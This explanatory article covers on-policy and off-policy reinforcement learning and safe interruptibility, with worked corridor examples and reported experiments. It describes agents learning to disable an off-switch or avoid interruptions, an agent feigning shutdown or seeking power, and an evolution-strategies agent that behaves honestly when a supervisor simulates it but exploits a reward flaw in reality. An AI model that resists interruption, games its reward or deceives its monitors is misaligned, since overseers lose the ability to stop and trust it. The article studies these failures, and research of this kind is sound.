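# Why practical deep reinforcement learning blurs the line between on-policy and off-policy learning, and what that means for interruptions

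## What do on-policy and off-policy mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its algorithms traditionally fall into two families, on-policy and off-policy, whose textbook examples are SARSA and Q-learning respectively. On-policy algorithms learn how good an action is given how the agent actually behaves afterwards, including its mistakes. Off-policy algorithms learn how good an action would be if the agent behaved in some other way afterwards, usually the best way it has found so far.

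The difference matters for safety when a person can interrupt the agent. Suppose an operator sometimes halts a robot partway through a job. An algorithm that counts those halts among the consequences of taking the job will assign the job a lower value, and may steer the robot towards work where nobody halts it. An algorithm that ignores the halts doesn't create this incentive. The same difference affects how an agent responds to changes in itself, such as a damaged motor or a habit of trying random moves. In their textbook forms, SARSA takes both interruptions and these changes into account, while Q-learning ignores them. Most algorithms in practical use combine elements of both.

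### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning is usually formalised as an agent interacting with its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent observes a state S, a description of the situation, and takes an action A. The environment then returns a number, the reward R, and a new state S′. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Sutton and Barto require the state to include everything about the past that affects the future. They also treat anything the agent cannot change at will, usually including a robot's own motors, as part of the environment. It is less obvious whether an operator's override is part of the environment. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), instead treat it as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, and the definitions below do the same.

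A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment until the episode (one run of the task) ends. Many tasks give later rewards less weight, through a discount γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 1 they all count in full.

SARSA and Q-learning both estimate action values. The action value q_π(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. An action therefore has no definite value until one specifies how the agent will behave later. Sutton and Barto give the example of a golf hole on which every stroke gives a reward of −1. The tee has a value of −3 for a player who uses the best club each time and −6 for a player who only putts.

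Values at neighbouring steps constrain each other. The value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of whatever state and action come next, averaged over the possibilities:

q_π(s, a) = average of (R + γ · q_π(S′, A′)), with A′ drawn from π

This is the Bellman equation, and it allows learning to start before an episode is over. The algorithm uses its current estimate for the next state and action in place of the rewards still to come, which is called bootstrapping. Similarly, a commuter who expected a half-hour drive home can raise that estimate while stuck in traffic, before getting home.

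### The one term that differs

SARSA and Q-learning each keep a table Q with one estimate for every pair of state and action. (The deep versions put a neural network in place of the table.) After the agent has taken A in S, received R and arrived in S′, each algorithm moves the entry Q(S, A) a little way towards a target. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far:

new Q(S, A) = (1 − α) · old Q(S, A) + α · target

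The targets are:

SARSA: R + γ · **Q(S′, A′)**

Q-learning: R + γ · **maxₐ Q(S′, a)**

Only the bold term differs. In SARSA, A′ is the action the agent took next, and the algorithm is named after the sequence S, A, R, S′, A′. Q-learning uses the highest estimate available in S′, whether or not the agent takes that action next. If the agent always acts greedily, meaning that it takes the action with the highest estimate, the two targets are the same. They differ when something, usually exploration, makes the agent take a different action. An ε-greedy agent, for example, explores by picking an action at random with probability ε and acts greedily the rest of the time.

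Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove a convergence result for a general update that covers both algorithms. The update's target is R + γ · Q(S′, A′), where A′ may come from any rule, provided that the rule itself converges and some set of values is consistent with it. If every state-action pair keeps appearing in the data and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to a fixed point, a set of values that further updates leave unchanged on average. These are the values of an agent that picks all its later actions by that rule. We can therefore tell which policy an algorithm evaluates by looking at where the next action in its target comes from.

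Q-learning updates its values as if the agent will always take the best action, and the fixed point of these updates is the set of optimal values. The agent's behaviour affects only which table entries get updated. SARSA updates its values using the action the agent takes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which credits SARSA to Rummery and Niranjan in 1994, a SARSA agent that explores at a constant rate ends up with the values of its exploring policy. It reaches the optimal values only if exploration fades to nothing while the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

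Sutton and Barto show the consequence on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off because of its random moves. SARSA learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training, even though Q-learning better estimates what an agent that made no random moves could achieve.

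The amount of exploration can even change which action has the higher value under SARSA. *On-Policy Learning*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, compares two actions, "up" and "right", from one starting state. Q-learning's values for them are 23.28 and 19.48, however much the agent explores. With 10% exploration, SARSA's values are 13.95 and 13.04. With 20% exploration on the same task, they are 7.90 and 9.27. "Right" now has the higher value because "up" leads to a place where random moves are dangerous.

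### What the label describes

The behaviour policy, written μ here, is the policy that produced the actions in the data. The target policy, π, is the policy whose values the algorithm estimates. Sutton and Barto call a method on-policy if it evaluates or improves the policy that makes the decisions, and off-policy if it evaluates or improves a policy other than the one that generated the data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction. It adds that the main advantage of off-policy methods is that they can learn from human demonstrators or a conventional controller, though learning tends to be slower and less stable.

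This definition conflates whose actions produce the data with whose behaviour the target evaluates, and people use "on-policy" for either. For example, an algorithm that "needs on-policy data" must learn from experience collected by the current version of the agent, while the statement that SARSA "learns on-policy values" is about the target.

The answers can differ. A Q-learning agent that learns as it goes collects all its data with its latest policy, but its target evaluates a greedy policy that it doesn't follow exactly. If SARSA's update is applied to a log of a human driver's trips, the target matches the data exactly, because the next action in the log is the human's own. The result is an estimate of the value of that person's driving, which may have little to do with the policy anyone is trying to train.

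*The Actor-Advisor* (2019) calls the usual definition "sometimes unclear" for actor-critic algorithms, in which one component (the actor) selects actions and another (the critic) estimates values. The difficulty is that the actor's policy and the behaviour policy are normally the same but do not have to be. The paper introduces the term "on-actor" for a critic that evaluates the actor's policy, whichever policy produced the data.

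Interruptions create the same gap in a plain SARSA agent. In an interruption, an operator or a safety system replaces the agent's action with another. The chosen action is the one the agent's policy selected, and the executed action is the one that reached the environment. The behaviour policy μ describes executed actions, so it includes the replacement actions even if the agent's own policy never changes.

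### The corridor

A small example makes the difference measurable. An agent at a junction can take a detour with a guaranteed reward of 0.8 or enter a corridor of 30 states. In each corridor state, it can "stop", which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or "go on", which leads to the next state with no reward. In the last state, "go on" ends the episode with a reward of 1. Rewards are not discounted, and the agent's own exploration fades to zero.

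In every corridor state, there is a probability q = 0.02 that an operator replaces the agent's action with "stop", and the data contain the executed action. The dilemma resembles one in Orseau and Armstrong, where a warehouse robot can earn a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors or 1 for fetching them from outside, but half the time rain forces a human to shut it down and carry it in.

Langlois and Everitt's theorem assumes a discount factor below 1. This setting has no discounting, but every episode ends within 31 actions, so we can work backwards from the end.

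Under Q-learning, "go on" has value 1 in state 30 and "stop" has value 0. In state 29, the value of "go on" is the reward of 0 plus the larger of those two values, which makes 1. The same calculation repeats all the way back, so entering the corridor has value 1.00. The operator's stops appear in the data, but each one updates only the entry for "stop", whose value of 0 is never the larger one. Since 1.00 is greater than 0.8, the agent enters.

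SARSA also gives "go on" in state 30 the value 1, because the record shows that action only when the agent really did go on. The change comes one state earlier. After "go on" in state 29, the next executed action is "go on" 98% of the time and "stop" 2% of the time, so

Q(29, go on) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

Each state further back multiplies the value by another 0.98, so entering from the junction is worth 0.98³⁰ = 0.545. This is well below 0.8, so the agent takes the detour.

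| Action | Q-learning | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Go on, state 30 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Go on, state 29 | 1.00 | 0.980 |
| Go on, state 20 | 1.00 | 0.817 |
| Go on, state 10 | 1.00 | 0.668 |
| Go on, state 1 | 1.00 | 0.557 |
| Enter, junction | 1.00 | 0.545 |

An algorithm's sensitivity is how much the learned value of an action depends on interruptions or self-changes that follow it. For entering the corridor, it is 0.455 under SARSA and zero under Q-learning. A rare interruption lowers the SARSA value this much only because the corridor is long. With 11 states, SARSA would value entering at 0.801 and the agent would still go in, but with 12 the value would fall to 0.785. With all 30 states, the agent stops entering once q exceeds about 0.74%.

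SARSA also arrives at 0.545 without an operator if the agent explores forever with ε = 0.04. A random choice between two actions selects "stop" half the time, so the agent stops itself in 2% of corridor states. A fault that froze the agent at the same rate would have the same effect. The next-action term records what the agent did next but not why, so interruptions and self-changes (damage, a shift in exploration, or the agent's own further learning) should be analyzed together.

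Which of the two values is right depends on what the designer wants. While the operator stays on duty, an agent that enters the corridor collects an average of 0.545 per episode, so the Q-learning agent, which never revises its estimate, does worse than it would on the detour. If the operator is there only during training, 1.00 is the correct value afterwards. The SARSA agent would then keep taking the detour, and because it would explore very little by that point, it would rarely enter the corridor and learn that the interruptions had ended.

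On-policy algorithms do not always produce the low number. Langlois and Everitt show that even SARSA may not, because there are two reasonable ways to run it when somebody modifies the agent's actions. Empirical SARSA, as they call it, takes A′ from the record of executed actions, as above. Virtual SARSA draws a fresh A′ from the agent's own policy in S′ and disregards what the operator did there. In the corridor, once exploration has faded, that fresh draw is always "go on", so the entrance has the value 1.00, just as under Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt still class virtual SARSA as on-policy. An algorithm's response to interruptions therefore depends on the source of the next action in the target rather than on whether the algorithm is labelled on-policy or off-policy.

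## What does the theory promise about interruptions and self-changes?

In the corridor example, the operator's stops counted as part of the agent's behaviour. If they counted as part of the environment instead, like bad weather, no choice of algorithm would make the agent disregard them. In a world where corridors halt agents in 2% of their states, entering really is worth 0.545, and any competent learner would eventually find this out. Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. What the agent learns from it then depends on how its algorithm treats the agent's own behaviour, and the designer can choose that.

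### Interruptions as a change of policy

An interruption scheme has three parts. The function I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal or the robot is close to a cliff. The interruption policy π^INT selects the actions during the interruption, such as stopping the motors. The number θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect once something has called for it. The operator INT^θ combines all of these with the agent's own policy π, known as the base policy:

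INT^θ(π)(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π^INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

The result is the behaviour policy μ. In the corridor, π^INT always selects "stop" and θ · I(s) is 0.02 in every state. If the base policy always selects "go on", then INT^θ(π) selects "stop" with probability 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. The designer sets θ, which is the chance that the agent obeys after people have pressed the button, not how often they press it.

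A base policy is safely interruptible if interruptions during learning do not stop it from becoming optimal for the original task. After the interrupted agent has run for t steps, the test compares the return the base policy would collect if interruptions then stopped with the return the optimal policy would collect from the same point. The gap must shrink to zero as t grows. This must hold for any I and any π^INT, with some sequence of θ that rises to 1. (A weaker version requires only the average gap over time to vanish.) Because both policies start from wherever the interrupted agent ended up, the test does not penalise the agent for opportunities already lost to interruptions.

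The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley describes the goal more simply. The agent should act as though people will never interrupt it again, however often they have before. This rules out seeking interruptions as well as avoiding them. An agent might seek them if, for example, the interruption policy tended to lead it to states with high reward.

The theorems matter only for agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. If training ends before the first interruption, a designer can train the agent to the optimal policy and apply INT^θ afterwards.

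### Why the highest-earning policy fails

Orseau and Armstrong show that the policy that collects the most reward given that interruptions happen is not, in general, safely interruptible. Their example has two states and a discount of 0.5. In state s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, while action b gives a reward of 0.9 and stays in s₁. In s₂, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives none. Interruptions occur only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b.

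Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in s₁ and taking b is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so a is better.

Now let θ be 0.5. The agent that takes a still gets 1 on the first step. On the second step it is in s₂, where half the time it gets nothing, so that step contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. From the third step on it can get at most 1 per step, which contributes at most 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. The total is at most

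1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75

The true value is lower, because this sum leaves out every interruption after the second step. Taking b is still worth 1.8, since nobody interrupts the agent in s₁. The policy with the highest return therefore stays in s₁ forever and earns 0.2 less than the agent could if the interruptions stopped, a gap that further training does not close. As θ rises towards 1, the bound on a falls to 1.5, so staying in s₁ looks even better.

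### Why Q-learning passes and SARSA does not

Q-learning's target does not depend on what the agent does next, so θ does not appear in the equation that defines the fixed point. As long as every entry keeps getting updates, the estimates converge to the optimal values, and a base policy that becomes greedy with respect to them becomes optimal.

SARSA's target contains the next executed action, which sometimes comes from π^INT. Once exploration has faded, its fixed point satisfies

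Q(s, a) = average of R + γ · [θ · I(S′) · Q(S′, A_INT) + (1 − θ · I(S′)) · maxₐ′ Q(S′, a′)]

where A_INT is an action drawn from π^INT. The corridor's 0.98 and 0.02 are the two weights in this equation. Without interruptions, SARSA does reach the optimal values when exploration fades, so one might expect it to do so here too. But the influence of exploration goes to zero during training, whereas θ goes to one. In the two-state example, SARSA settles on b.

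A small change, which Orseau and Armstrong call Safe SARSA, fixes this. It uses the same update as virtual SARSA, with the next action drawn from the base policy. This removes θ from the equation, and the values converge to the optimal ones as exploration fades.

### What the theorems require

The results for Q-learning and Safe SARSA rest on these conditions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions, each pair has its own table entry, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
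- Rewards are bounded, and the step size shrinks fast enough to average out noise but slowly enough that learning never stalls.
- The base policy's exploration fades to zero.
- The executed policy nevertheless tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- Interruptions stay random: θ approaches 1, but slowly enough to leave room for exploration.

The last three are in tension. An agent learns about an untried action only if it explores and no interruption overrides it. In the worst case, where the operator tries to interrupt at every step, the chance of this for a given action is (1/m) · ε · (1 − θ), with m actions available. Orseau and Armstrong shrink both ε and 1 − θ in proportion to 1/√n, where n counts visits to the state. Their product then shrinks like 1/n, and because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the agent never stops trying the action. If both shrank like 1/n,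 the product would shrink like 1/n², and the sum of 1/n² over all visits is only about 1.64. With two actions, the agent could then expect less than one such try in its lifetime.

The corridor shows why randomness matters. Suppose the operator stops the agent every time it reaches state 15. The agent never carries out "go on" there, so that table entry keeps its starting value. If the table starts at zero, both actions in state 15 have the value 0, and this carries back to the junction, where Q-learning values entering at 0 instead of 1.00. That is a larger drop than the 2% stops cause for SARSA. If the table starts at 5, Q-learning values entering at 5, and the agent keeps walking into a corridor it can never finish.

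Because interruptions take effect at random, the button sometimes does nothing. Under another permitted schedule, the probability that an interruption is ignored, 1 − θ, shrinks like 1/log t, where t counts steps. With a constant of 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps and 5% after a billion. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt constantly, and that θ can rise faster in practice. An operator who intervenes in 2% of states leaves the agent plenty of room to explore even if every intervention succeeds.

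The need for a table is harder to relax, because updating one estimate in a neural network shifts many others, and the convergence proof no longer applies. However, Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, so the result shows only that a very capable agent can have this property.

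### Before the limit, and beyond one agent

Convergence can take a long time. If the corridor table starts at zero, one-step Q-learning needs at least 31 trips before the value of entering rises above zero, even with a step size of 1, because each trip propagates the final reward back by only one state. Interruptions slow learning down by cutting trips short.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define a version of safe interruptibility for each update. The agent must keep exploring everything, and given the current estimates, the state and the executed action, the new estimate must not depend on θ. Q-learning's update meets this second condition from the first step. SARSA's does not, because each sample includes a next action that the interruption policy may have chosen. Even Q-learning's behaviour during training may still depend on interruptions, because they can make some estimates more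 accurate than others at any given moment.

Their main concern is groups of agents. They describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to do so when Bob's car is close. Bob's car can therefore get more reward by tailgating, which keeps Adam from braking. Nobody has ever interrupted Bob's car, and Adam's braking is part of its environment, so the interruption can't be treated as a change in the learner's own policy. They propose that agents detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

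Interruptions can harm an agent with a memory even after it has stopped learning. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose networks carry information from one step to the next. They flew each mission twice from the same starting conditions, once with an override and once without. Overrides made collisions more likely after the drone regained control, partly because of what remained in its memory. When the researchers copied the interrupted drone's memory into the uninterrupted one, the latter's collision rate rose by 4.6%. Wiping the memory when control returned made matters worse because it also discarded useful information. Networks that received a signal marking the override had collision rates of 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the standard network. Safe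 interruptibility concerns what an agent learns to value, so it does not rule out these collisions, which can happen even when the agent has learned the right values.

### What indifference leaves open

Policy documents use "interruptibility" more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The theorems only remove a learned reason to tamper. They do not make tampering impossible or cover reversing an action. They also require θ to stay below 1 whenever constant interruptions would block exploration, which conflicts with being able to interrupt "at any point".

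Acting as if no interruption will come has its own drawbacks for an agent that can reason about people. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) discusses an agent that plans as if its shutdown signal will stay off. Such an agent has no reason to disable or protect the shutdown button. If it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the agent otherwise, it may pretend to shut down when they press the button, or seek enough power that it no longer has to pretend. A table of corridor values doesn't pose this risk because it contains no model of the operators.

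Some methods deliberately train robots to avoid human intervention rather than to be indifferent to it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyses these methods and shows that a simulated lander can avoid intervention by never approaching the ground.

### Actions modified for any reason

An agent's executed action can differ from its chosen one for many reasons, including interruptions, a worn actuator, a safety filter or a compressed copy of the policy. Langlois and Everitt cover all of these with the modified-action Markov decision process. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning task plus one extra function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. INT^θ is a special case. P_A is more general because it can depend on the whole policy, so a supervisor can base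 what it allows in one state on what the agent would do in another.

They call π the virtual policy and the distribution of executed actions the empirical policy, and virtual SARSA and empirical SARSA are named after these. If every state-action pair keeps appearing in the data, Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the unmodified task, whatever P_A is. Virtual SARSA does too, provided its exploration fades.

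Empirical SARSA has a weaker guarantee. It converges if a consistent set of values exists, and sometimes none does. In the paper's counterexample, with a discount of 0.9, actions 1 and 2 end the episode with values of 2 and −2, respectively. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. If the policy selects action 3 with certainty, the environment executes action 2 instead; otherwise it executes whichever action the agent chose. Without this interruption, action 3 is worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so a greedy agent should always choose it. But once the agent always chooses it, the environment executes action 2 next, and action 3 is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. The agent should then switch to action 1, which ends the interruptions and makes action 3 the better choice again.

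An agent can avoid modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are rarer, for example by disabling an off-switch, or it can adjust its policy so as not to trigger them. The algorithms differ in which of these they reward:

| Algorithm | Steers towards states with fewer modifications | Adjusts its policy to avoid triggering them |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual SARSA | No | No |
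| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and move towards those that collect the most reward, so anything that affects total reward affects the result. They keep no table of action values. Empirical SARSA falls in between because each entry in its table describes an action that was actually executed. The entry therefore accounts for modifications that follow the action, but not for the chance that choosing it would lead to a different one being executed. In a one-step task where the environment favoured whatever the policy made unlikely, empirical SARSA did as badly as Q-learning, with an average reward of −0.46, while evolution strategies reached 0.55.

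### Does the on-policy label predict the response?

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) hypothesised in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning are safely interruptible because they are indifferent to the behaviour policy, while on-policy algorithms such as SARSA are not, although a simple modification can sometimes make them so. They expected on-policy algorithms to do better when an agent can damage itself.

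They tested both ideas on small grids. In the off-switch grid, a robot passes a cell that freezes it half the time, unless it first detours over a button that disables the interruption. In the whisky grid, a flask on the way to a reward of 50 gives an immediate 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it then acts mostly at random. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button and drank the whisky. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, pressed the button. With a SARSA target, Rainbow avoided the whisky. These results fit the on-policy and off-policy labels, and they suggest that the tabular theory carries over to at least some small neural networks. But none of the on-policy agents drew a fresh next action from its own policy, so the experiments could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the target.

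Langlois and Everitt class virtual SARSA as on-policy because it evaluates the agent's current policy and takes no maximum over actions, yet it ends up behaving like Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they respond differently from virtual SARSA and from each other.

This disagreement is partly about words. If the behaviour policy includes the operator's replacements, virtual SARSA evaluates a different policy from the one that produced the data, so one could call it off-policy. The old rule would then classify both versions of SARSA correctly. But it still wouldn't explain why evolution strategies and empirical SARSA differ. To apply it, one would also first have to check where the target's next action comes from, and that check already gives the answer.

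An experiment that Langlois and Everitt call simulation-oversight shows the difference. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation or in reality, and with 10% probability it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest completion gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 and 3. Aborting gives −3. Whenever the agent is in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor replaces the real action with "abort".

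They trained four algorithms, 100 times each, for ten million steps per run. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all of its runs:

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
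| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

The last column is calculated from the rewards. For Q-learning, the value is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6, whereas the agent's own estimate for choosing reality is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The agent keeps trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor keeps stopping it.

Empirical SARSA learns that the supervisor tends to abort its episodes in reality, so it falls back on exploiting the flaw in simulation. It never learns that behaving honestly in simulation would let it exploit the flaw in reality without being aborted. In simulation, its entry for exploiting is 1 and its entry for completing is 0, and neither reflects what happens in reality. Evolution strategies score the policy as a whole and do find this connection, so they produce an agent that behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality.

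The algorithm with the highest reward thus produced the most deceptive agent. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable here because they try to exploit the flaw openly, which reveals it to the supervisor. That advantage depends on the supervisor reliably catching these attempts.

In versions of the two earlier grids, agents trained with Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off-switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that doesn't account for an operator's override also doesn't account for damage the agent does to itself, because both appear in the data as actions the policy did not choose.

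### Three kinds of self-change

The whisky result depends on how the whisky affects the agent. In the original grid, it raises the agent's exploration rate. Langlois and Everitt instead left the agent's policy unchanged and replaced 90% of the actions it chose with random ones. The agent moves erratically in both versions, but virtual SARSA treats them differently, so it helps to distinguish altered actions, altered exploration and the agent's own learning.

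An action is altered when something replaces it after the policy has chosen it, as when a fault freezes a motor. The modified-action theorems fully cover this case if the data contain the executed action and the rule for replacing actions stays the same. Q-learning and virtual SARSA ignore the change, while empirical SARSA accounts for it.

Altered exploration is a change in the policy itself. Virtual SARSA draws its next action from that policy, so the draw includes the extra random moves. In the original whisky grid it should therefore count the cost of drinking, unlike in the modified one. The corridor gives exact figures, using the two sources of stops that had the same effect on ordinary SARSA:

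| Why the agent stops in 2% of states | Q-learning | Virtual SARSA | Empirical SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator or a fault replaces its action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.545 |
| It explores forever with ε = 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

The theorems cover only part of this case. The general convergence result allows any next-action rule that converges over time, including one with a fixed amount of exploration. But the results showing that SARSA converges to the optimal values, with or without interruptions, all assume that exploration fades to zero, so they do not apply to an agent whose exploration rises and stays high.

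The theorems barely cover the third kind of change, the agent's own learning. They assume that the policy converges, meaning that learning eventually stops changing it, and they describe the values that remain. They do not cover how an agent will value an action whose main consequence is to change what it learns later, or what happens when an operator changes the agent's goals. MIRI treats goal changes as a separate problem and has worked on making agents indifferent to them.

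Until the policy has converged, even SARSA does not evaluate exactly the policy the agent is following. With a constant step size of 0.1, each update keeps 90% of the old estimate, so after seven more visits to a state-action pair, about 48% (0.9⁷) of its estimate still comes from earlier targets. If the policy has changed in the meantime, almost half of the estimate reflects how the agent used to behave.

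## Is Expected SARSA on-policy or off-policy?

Virtual SARSA ignores an operator because it draws a fresh next action from the agent's own policy instead of reading one from the record. Expected SARSA draws no action at all. It averages over every action available in the next state, weighting each by the probability that some policy π would take it:

Expected SARSA: R + γ · Σₐ π(a | S′) · Q(S′, a)

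Σₐ means a sum over all actions a. If two actions are available in S′, with estimates of 1 and 0, and π picks the first 98% of the time, the average is 0.98.

Researchers classify Expected SARSA differently. *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* (Van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) presents it as a variation on SARSA, the classic on-policy method, and averages the next action values using the behaviour policy's probabilities. *Expected Sarsa(λ) with Control Variate for Variance Reduction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls a multi-step version "an important off-policy algorithm" and uses the probabilities of a target policy that may differ from the behaviour policy. Both descriptions are accurate because π in the formula can be either policy.

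### Whose probabilities?

If π is the greedy policy, it always chooses the action with the highest estimate, so the average equals the maximum. Expected SARSA is then the same as Q-learning.

If π is the agent's own policy, including its exploration, Expected SARSA's average equals the average of virtual SARSA's random draws over many visits. The two algorithms have the same fixed point, so the operator's interruptions don't affect the values this version converges to either.

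The probabilities can also be estimated from how often each action appears in the log. If the agent has visited a corridor state 500 times and the log shows "stop" on 10 of those visits, the algorithm gives "stop" a weight of 0.02, whether the agent or the operator chose it. It then learns the interrupted values, as empirical SARSA does. A designer might do this when nobody knows the behaviour policy, as with a log of human driving. But the frequencies adapt slowly. If the operator then left and the agent visited the state another 500 times without stopping, the weight would still be 0.01.

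Van Hasselt (2011), in *Insights in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the choice explicit by giving the algorithm a separate "estimation policy" and calls the result General Q-learning, which is the one-step case of a multi-step method called tree backup. If the estimation policy becomes greedy in the limit, the values converge to the optimal ones under the usual conditions on step sizes and rewards. The behaviour policy only has to keep trying every action in every state and never has to become greedy, so it can include an operator's overrides forever, as long as they leave room for this exploration.

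This works without correcting for who chose the actions. The update for Q(S, A) starts after A has happened, so it doesn't matter whether the agent or the operator selected A. The only later choice in a one-step target is the action in S′, and the formula handles it by averaging over the target policy's action probabilities.

Under the usual definition, the label depends on the operator, as it does for virtual SARSA. An agent that averages over its own policy is on-policy until someone interrupts it and then becomes off-policy, even though its code and fixed point haven't changed. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) defines the terms differently and allows off-policy algorithms to update on "hypothetical actions", meaning ones the agent did not execute. Expected SARSA's average usually includes such actions,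 so by this definition it would be off-policy even with no operator.

### Why average at all?

People adopted Expected SARSA to reduce noise, not to control how an agent responds to interruptions. In the corridor with no operator, an agent that explores forever with ε = 0.04 stops itself 2% of the time. After "go on" in state 29, SARSA's target is 1 on 98% of visits and 0 on the other 2%. Expected SARSA's target is 0.98 every time, once the estimates for state 30 have settled. Both targets average 0.98, but SARSA's has a variance of 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and Expected SARSA's has none.

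Van Hasselt proves the general version. With no discounting, the extra variance in SARSA's target is the variance of the next action's estimated value under the policy, averaged over the possible next states. Expected SARSA therefore helps most when the agent explores a lot and the available actions have very different values. Lower variance also allows a larger step size. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that in a deterministic environment, Expected SARSA can use a step size of 1, which replaces the old estimate completely at each update. With that step size, SARSA's estimate for state 29 would jump between 1 and 0.

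Expected SARSA's practical gains over SARSA vary. In one of van Hasselt's experiments, the agent moves through a small grid where the shortest route to the goal takes five actions. The goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives +100 or −100 at random. Over the first 1,000 steps, Expected SARSA collected an average of 4.45 per step and SARSA 4.13, with a standard error of 0.09 for each across 1,000 runs. An optimal agent would average 20. Much of the noise in this task comes from the rewards, and averaging over actions can't remove that. SARSA did better on a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Van Hasselt suggests that SARSA's noisier updates may have helped the car first reach the top by accident.

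The proof that the two targets have the same mean assumes that the next action comes from the policy in the formula. An operator who interrupts the agent breaks this assumption. Suppose exploration has faded and the operator stops the agent in 2% of corridor states. SARSA's target in state 29 still averages 0.98, but Expected SARSA's target is 1.00 because it averages over the agent's own policy. An engineer who replaced SARSA with Expected SARSA to reduce noise would also raise the value of entering the corridor from 0.545 to 1.00, and the agent would stop taking the detour.

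The same problem can arise when the agent changes itself. SARSA picks up any change in behaviour from the data, whatever caused it, but Expected SARSA picks up only changes included in the action probabilities it uses. In the original whisky grid, where drinking raises the exploration rate to 0.9, Expected SARSA accounts for the harm only if the programmer uses the raised rate for states after the drink. If the code uses the sober rate everywhere, the target is calculated as if the agent were still sober, and the whisky looks harmless.

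### An agent that avoids its own mistakes

The corridor can separate the two influences. Let the operator again stop the agent in 2% of states, and let the agent explore forever with ε = 0.02, so that it stops itself 1% of the time. If the average uses the agent's own policy, then

Q(29, go on) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

and each earlier state multiplies the value by another 0.99. Entering is worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.740, which is less than 0.8, so the agent prefers the detour.

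A designer who knows the operator's interruption rate can also build it into the average, with or without the agent's exploration. This gives four versions:

| Probabilities in the average | Chance of "stop" per state | Value of entering | Responds to operator | Responds to own exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 0 | 1.000 | No | No |
| Agent's own policy | 0.0100 | 0.740 | No | Yes |
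| Greedy policy plus operator's stops | 0.0200 | 0.545 | Yes | No |
| Executed actions | 0.0298 | 0.403 | Yes | Yes |

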